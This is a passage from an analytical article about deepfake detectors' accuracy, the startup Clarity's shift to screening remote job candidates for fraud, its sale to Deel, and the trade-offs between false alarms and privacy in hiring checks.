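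Open-source detectors did badly. The standard measure is AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. GenConViT, the best of the three video detectors, had scored 0.96 on older academic test sets and fell to 0.63.

The commercial tools did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from seven suppliers, including Reality Defender and Hive but not Clarity, and withheld the names behind the scores because of their contracts. These were the best results:

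| Material | Accuracy | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% |
| Images | 82% | 71% |

The audio result probably makes the detectors look better than they are, because the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. The best image detector was almost always right when it labelled an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. No commercial model reached 90% accuracy. The researchers treat that figure as a minimum for trained human analysts because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items.

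Commercial tools' lead may also be small. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised a simple open-source method's score on the images from about 63% to 81% by adjusting its training settings, which put it one point behind the best commercial tool. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' main advantage is their training data. If so, Clarity's wartime work may have been worth more as a source of fresh fakes than as income.

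Later tests are not much more encouraging. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of real political incidents. The best academic and government detectors reached an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but most detectors were much worse on video than on images, and simple manipulations could cause them to make errors.

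In 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues compared 36 detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult. The five commercial services, which again did not include Clarity, had the best typical results. Because 79 of the images were fake, a program that called everything fake would have been 79% accurate without being able to tell real images from fake ones. The researchers therefore ranked detectors by a measure on which such a program scores zero. But with only 21 real images, one extra false alarm changes a detector's false alarm rate by almost five percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

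People also struggle to detect fakes. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the best-known experts in digital forensics, has begun to fail his own tests of telling real media from AI creations. "I feel like I'm going blind," he told The New York Times, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). He remains confident in his full investigations, but they take time, and he thinks it is basically too late within 20 minutes of a fake's appearance. This is an argument for detection software that is both fast and right the first time.

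Farid has a commercial interest in the subject because his company, GetReal, sells detectors, but he stresses how hard it is to keep false alarms down. If the software keeps flagging real colleagues as fake, he said in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, people will ignore it like a car alarm. If one call in 1,000 is fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls will raise about ten false alarms for every fake it catches.

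Farid is more hopeful about live calls than about files. Someone faking a file can work on it all day and release only the best version. On a call, the forger has to produce the fake in real time, and after five seconds a detector has hundreds of frames to examine. If he is right, detecting fakes on video calls, which Clarity was just introducing a product to do in early 2024, was technically easier than detecting them in the war footage that made the company known.

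## The turn to hiring fraud and the sale to Deel

If Farid is right, remote job interviews suit a detector better than war footage does, because they are live video calls. They are also a better market for a detection company. An employer can ask an applicant for a document, a selfie and a second conversation, while a newsroom can't ask whoever filmed a clip for identification. The employer also has good reason to pay for the check, because it is about to give the applicant a salary and access to its systems.

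### From media to job candidates

Clarity doesn't seem to have announced the change, but two versions of its home page show it. The older one, *Immunizing Enterprises from the threat of deepfakes*, offered businesses protection against deepfakes in general. The one in use by early 2026, *Secure your hiring process from AI*, was entirely about recruitment.

The turn to hiring fraud probably happened mostly in 2025. Around the middle of that year, at about the time he started his "Human Zero Day" podcast series, Matias gave an interview for AIM Research's *Fake Hires Are Cracking Into Real Companies*. He said that fake applicants often wanted access to a company's systems and data more than a salary. In ordinary phishing, fraudsters trick people into clicking a harmful link. Matias called fake applicants the next stage of this, in which "the attacker becomes the employee". For that reason,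 he wanted security staff to have a say in hiring.

Matias also said that any company hiring remotely at scale had probably already encountered a fake applicant without noticing. That may be true, but a company that has found no fakes can't disprove it, and Matias stood to gain if employers believed it because his company sold deepfake detection.

Clarity changed its chief technology officer in the same period. *Deel acquires Clarity* (Bouaziz, 2026), the announcement by Deel's chief executive, names Ziv Isaiah as co-founder and chief technology officer. Natalie Fridman held that post when Clarity raised its seed round and, according to Fridman's CV, worked at the company from 2023 to 2025. In *Joining Clarity*, an undated post, Isaiah describes meeting Matias several months before taking the job and thanks the investors who had already backed the company.

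So Isaiah joined an existing company, and "co-founder" was probably a title that came with the job, as it sometimes does for senior people who join a start-up late. This would also explain why startupim lists a fourth founder whom the 2024 funding announcement left out. Neither the CV nor the post gives a reason for the change, but it did fit the new business. Fridman came from AI research and satellite imaging, while Isaiah had spent more than six years running nSure.ai, which fights payment fraud.

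Isaiah, in *Clarity's Hiring Fraud Handbook*, sorts the tricks into five kinds:

- CVs that AI invents and submits by the thousand
- software that feeds a candidate answers during the interview
- an "interview mule", an expert who sits the interview for someone else or speaks off camera while the candidate mouths the words
- stolen identities, or new ones assembled from stolen personal data
- deepfaked faces, voices and documents

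Clarity had started with deepfakes alone, so it had to expand its software. The product now compared a CV with the applicant's online profiles before anyone met them, monitored the interview, looked for AI help in skills tests and confirmed the person's identity before the final offer. Looking for AI help is different from catching impostors, because a real applicant can cheat too. Isaiah concedes that not every candidate who uses such help is malicious.

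### The engineer who almost got a laptop

Matias described one case in CTech's *Deel acquires Israeli deepfake security startup Clarity in $40-50 million deal*. A candidate had reached the final stages of hiring for an engineering job that would have given him access to a global company's most sensitive systems. The company was already using Clarity to check all its remote interactions.

The man who had sat through every interview was not who he claimed to be. He had a forged identity document, a LinkedIn profile and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Both online accounts had been created to make his story credible. Clarity's system flagged him just before the company sent the official offer and a laptop. Matias added that identities like this cost as little as $50 on the dark web.

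He didn't name the customer or say what gave the man away, so outsiders can't check the story. The man also may not have used a deepfake. He could have shown his own face and relied on a forged document and two invented profiles. In that case, carefully checking the document and the age of the profiles would have been more useful than a detector for faked video. If the case is typical, Clarity's newer checks mattered at least as much as the deepfake detection it was known for.

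Court cases are better evidence that the problem is real. Christina Chapman, an American, helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies, according to the IRS's July 2025 release *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. She admitted stealing the identities of 68 US citizens for the workers to use, the BBC reported in *US woman gets 8-year sentence for stealing identities*. A separate scheme used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The two men sentenced ran "laptop farms", places where an accomplice keeps employers' laptops running so that a worker abroad seems to be at home in the United States.

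Stealing a real American's identity and finding somebody to look after a laptop requires no AI, yet people often cite the 300 companies as part of the deepfake problem. The National Law Review's *Your Next Data Breach May Start With a Job Interview* (2026), for example, attributes the hires at those companies to stolen identities and "AI-generated personas".

AI probably matters more for the volume of applications. TechSpective's *Who's Really on the Other End of That Job Interview?* (2026) describes a North Korean cell that the security company Nisos uncovered after a member of the cell applied for a job there. Between December 2024 and September 2025, 22 operatives submitted more than 170,000 applications and received 76 job offers. That rate of about one offer per 2,200 applications would be hopeless for an honest job-seeker, but the operatives averaged more than three offers each.

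On 31 July 2026, three days before Clarity's sale to Deel was announced, the United States and ten allies issued the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It warned that the workers' wages help fund nuclear weapons and missiles, and that the workers are an insider threat to the companies that employ them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told employers that the matter now concerned recruiting and immigration compliance as well as sanctions and cybersecurity.

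### What Deel bought

Deel announced the purchase on 3 August 2026. Ynetnews' *Deel snaps up deepfake defense startup Clarity as AI fraud surges* reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. CTech put the price at about $40 million to $50 million in cash and Deel shares, and The Next Web's *Deel acquires deepfake-detection startup Clarity as fake hire problem grows* put it at $45 million to $50 million. Neither outlet named a source for its figure.

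If the estimates are right, Deel paid about two and a half to three times the $16 million that Clarity had raised. That looks like a decent result for a company less than four years old, but the price alone isn't enough to work out what Matias or his investors made, which depends on how much of Clarity each owned, on what terms, and on the eventual value of shares in a private company. The purchase was small for Deel, at most 0.3% of its valuation of more than $17 billion.

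Deel got Clarity's technology and its engineering team, which became Deel's first dedicated cybersecurity division, according to The Next Web. It was Deel's fifteenth acquisition and its first in Israel. Deel had already been using Clarity's product in its own hiring before the purchase, but it has published no results from that use.

Deel also already had a way to check documents. Biometric Update's *Veriff supplies selfie biometric onboarding, fraud protection for global employee platform* reported in 2021 that Deel would offer selfie checks from Veriff, an identity verification company. According to Deel's technical documentation, a worker whose automated Veriff check fails several times submits images of the document and a selfie for manual review. Deel told Ynetnews that Clarity would complement, not replace, its outside background-check firms. Clarity therefore mostly added the screening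 of CVs and interviews before an offer and repeated checks afterwards.

Matias's new position is unclear. Bouaziz praises him in the announcement but doesn't give him a title at Deel. In *Deel acquires global cyber security company Clarity* (McNamara, 2026), Matias spoke of "joining Deel" to bring Clarity's vision to a much larger platform. In October, Disrupts' *Deel and Clarity on hiring fraud in the age of deepfakes* still presented him as Clarity's Michael Matias, alongside Deel's Bouaziz. He evidently still speaks publicly for the product, but he no longer runs an independent company.

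### Deel Security

Deel turned the purchase into a product within three months. Bramwell (2026), in *Deel Unveils Workforce Security Solution*, reported the launch of Deel Security on 30 October 2026. It offers continuous identity verification, which repeatedly checks that workers are who they claim to be, from application through employment.

*Deel launches security tool to spot fake remote hires* (Salivio, 2026) describes how the software works. It looks for warning signs in an applicant's CV and digital footprint. During interviews, it looks for deepfakes and for people standing in for the real candidate. Before an offer, it compares a live selfie with the photograph on a government-issued identity document. After hiring, it repeats identity checks only at key points in the person's employment, so "continuous" is a slight exaggeration.

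Recruiters see the warnings inside the software they already use to track applicants. The tool also keeps a record of each verification and connects to Okta, which manages employees' logins. A fraud specialist reviews every high-risk alert, and the customer makes the final decision about hiring or access.

Matias had argued for this approach in his 2025 interview with AIM Research. He borrowed it from "zero trust", a computer security principle that a network should keep checking each user and device instead of trusting them after one login. Bouaziz similarly argues that an impostor has to get through only once, because recruiters usually check a candidate and then pass the new employee to an IT department that assumes the check was sound. The person who passes the interview can also let someone else do the work, and no check before the offer would catch that.

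The recruitment writer Matt Staney reaches much the same conclusion in *Candidate Fraud Isn't a Screening Problem* (2026). Staney cites a survey of 500 American HR executives in which only 3% of fake hires were caught on their first day and nearly two-thirds took four days or more to detect. In another survey, of 3,000 hiring managers, 63% said they concentrated on fraud before the hire and 6% after it. Two other companies, HireVue and Pindrop, launched tools for the earlier stages in November 2026.

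Besides asking for repeated selfies, companies can find impostors after hiring by monitoring their networks. KnowBe4, a cybersecurity company, hired a North Korean engineer who had used a stolen identity and an altered stock photograph to pass background checks and four video interviews. According to AIM Research, the company caught him because its systems detected suspicious behaviour on the network. Companies with good network monitoring may gain less from Deel's later checks than those without it.

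### How common fakes are

Bouaziz and many others in this business quote a forecast by the research firm Gartner that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028. The Paypers, a payments news site, traces it to a survey that Gartner published in July 2025. The forecast concerns profiles rather than people. The 22 operatives in the Nisos case produced 170,000 applications, so a small number of fraudsters could raise the share of fake profiles without taking close to a quarter of the jobs.

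Deel also commissioned a survey to support the launch. Censuswide polled 1,011 HR professionals in Britain and the United States, and 66% said that suspicious remote applications had increased over the past year. Among HR leaders, 93% were worried about deepfake or AI-generated workers, but only 34% of respondents thought their current identity checks were no longer sufficient. Deel sells a product meant to address the problem, and the survey measures what HR staff suspect and fear. An application that looks suspicious may well be genuine, particularly now that honest applicants use AI to write their CVs.

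A count from one employer is more informative, though it also comes from a vendor. Fortune (2025) reports that Pindrop, which sells voice and video authentication, examined 827 applications for a developer job and found that roughly 100, or about one in eight, used fake identities. Deepfakes were much rarer. By its own account, Pindrop moved 440 candidates past the CV stage and found three more with links to North Korea, one of whom used a deepfake in a live interview. Pindrop puts the deepfake rate at 0.2% of applicants. One employer advertising a remote technical job is not a representative sample, but the gap between the rates of fake identities and deepfakes matters a great deal for any detector.

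To see why, take an invented example. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs, and a tool catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine candidates. These rates are made up and are not Clarity's. The results depend heavily on how many fakes there were to begin with:

| Share of candidates who are fake | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine people flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
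| 0.2% | 18 | 2 | 499 | 3% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 250 | 375 | 86% |

If 1% of applicants are fake, the tool flags 585 people, 495 of them genuine, although it works as well as it does at 25%. An employer that automatically rejected everyone it flagged would turn away more than five genuine applicants for each fake. If Gartner's forecast of 25% came true, six out of seven alerts would be right, but the employer would still wrongly flag 375 people.

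This is the best argument for Deel's human reviewers. A specialist can recheck the document, ask for another one or arrange another call, and can clear most genuine candidates this way. Review can't catch fakes the software missed, and it works only if the reviewer is prepared to disagree with the alert. A reviewer told that a candidate is high-risk may start to see ordinary behavior as a sign of fraud.

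### Objections from the applicant's side

Wrongly flagged applicants may never find out why they didn't get the job. Some people are more likely to be flagged wrongly than others. A check on digital footprints could count against someone who has changed their name or avoids social media, and a poor internet connection can make a real face look odd. Isaiah responds in the handbook that Clarity combines its detectors to catch more fakes without a surge in false alarms. But he gives no error rates, so an employer would have to take his word for it.

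Ophir Samson, who runs the interviewing company Ezra, recommends testing detectors on real and fake interview videos and counting both missed fakes and false alarms. In HRTech Cube's *HRTech Interview with Ophir Samson, Founder and Chief Executive Officer, Ezra*, Samson adds that some vendors couldn't withstand such scrutiny, and that a good tool presents several signals instead of a real-or-fake verdict. Ari Garcia, a recruiter at Quora, said on the podcast Offer Accepted that Garcia's team agreed on criteria for identifying fraud and trained interviewers to look for those signals instead of acting on a general suspicion.

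The other objection is to the new identity checks themselves, which The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn't need to be the CIA* (2026) called "a depressing consequence" of an AI arms race in recruitment. The checks also require a lot of personal data. An employer that once only looked at a passport may now hold a copy of it, a recording of the applicant's face and voice, and an analysis of their online presence, and may ask for more after they start work.

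Isaiah answers that Clarity has consent controls, limits how long it keeps data, and anonymises it. Clarity also holds a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls over a period. These are sensible protections against leaks and careless storage. But consent is weaker when someone who refuses may lose the job, and software can't confirm a person's identity from fully anonymous data.

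Employers could avoid some of this by meeting finalists in person. Isaiah rejects compulsory on-site interviews because they don't scale, are unfair to remote applicants and can still be gamed. That is obviously right for thousands of applicants. But when one finalist is about to get access to a company's most sensitive systems, like the engineer in Matias's story, a train ticket might cost the company less than hiring the wrong person.
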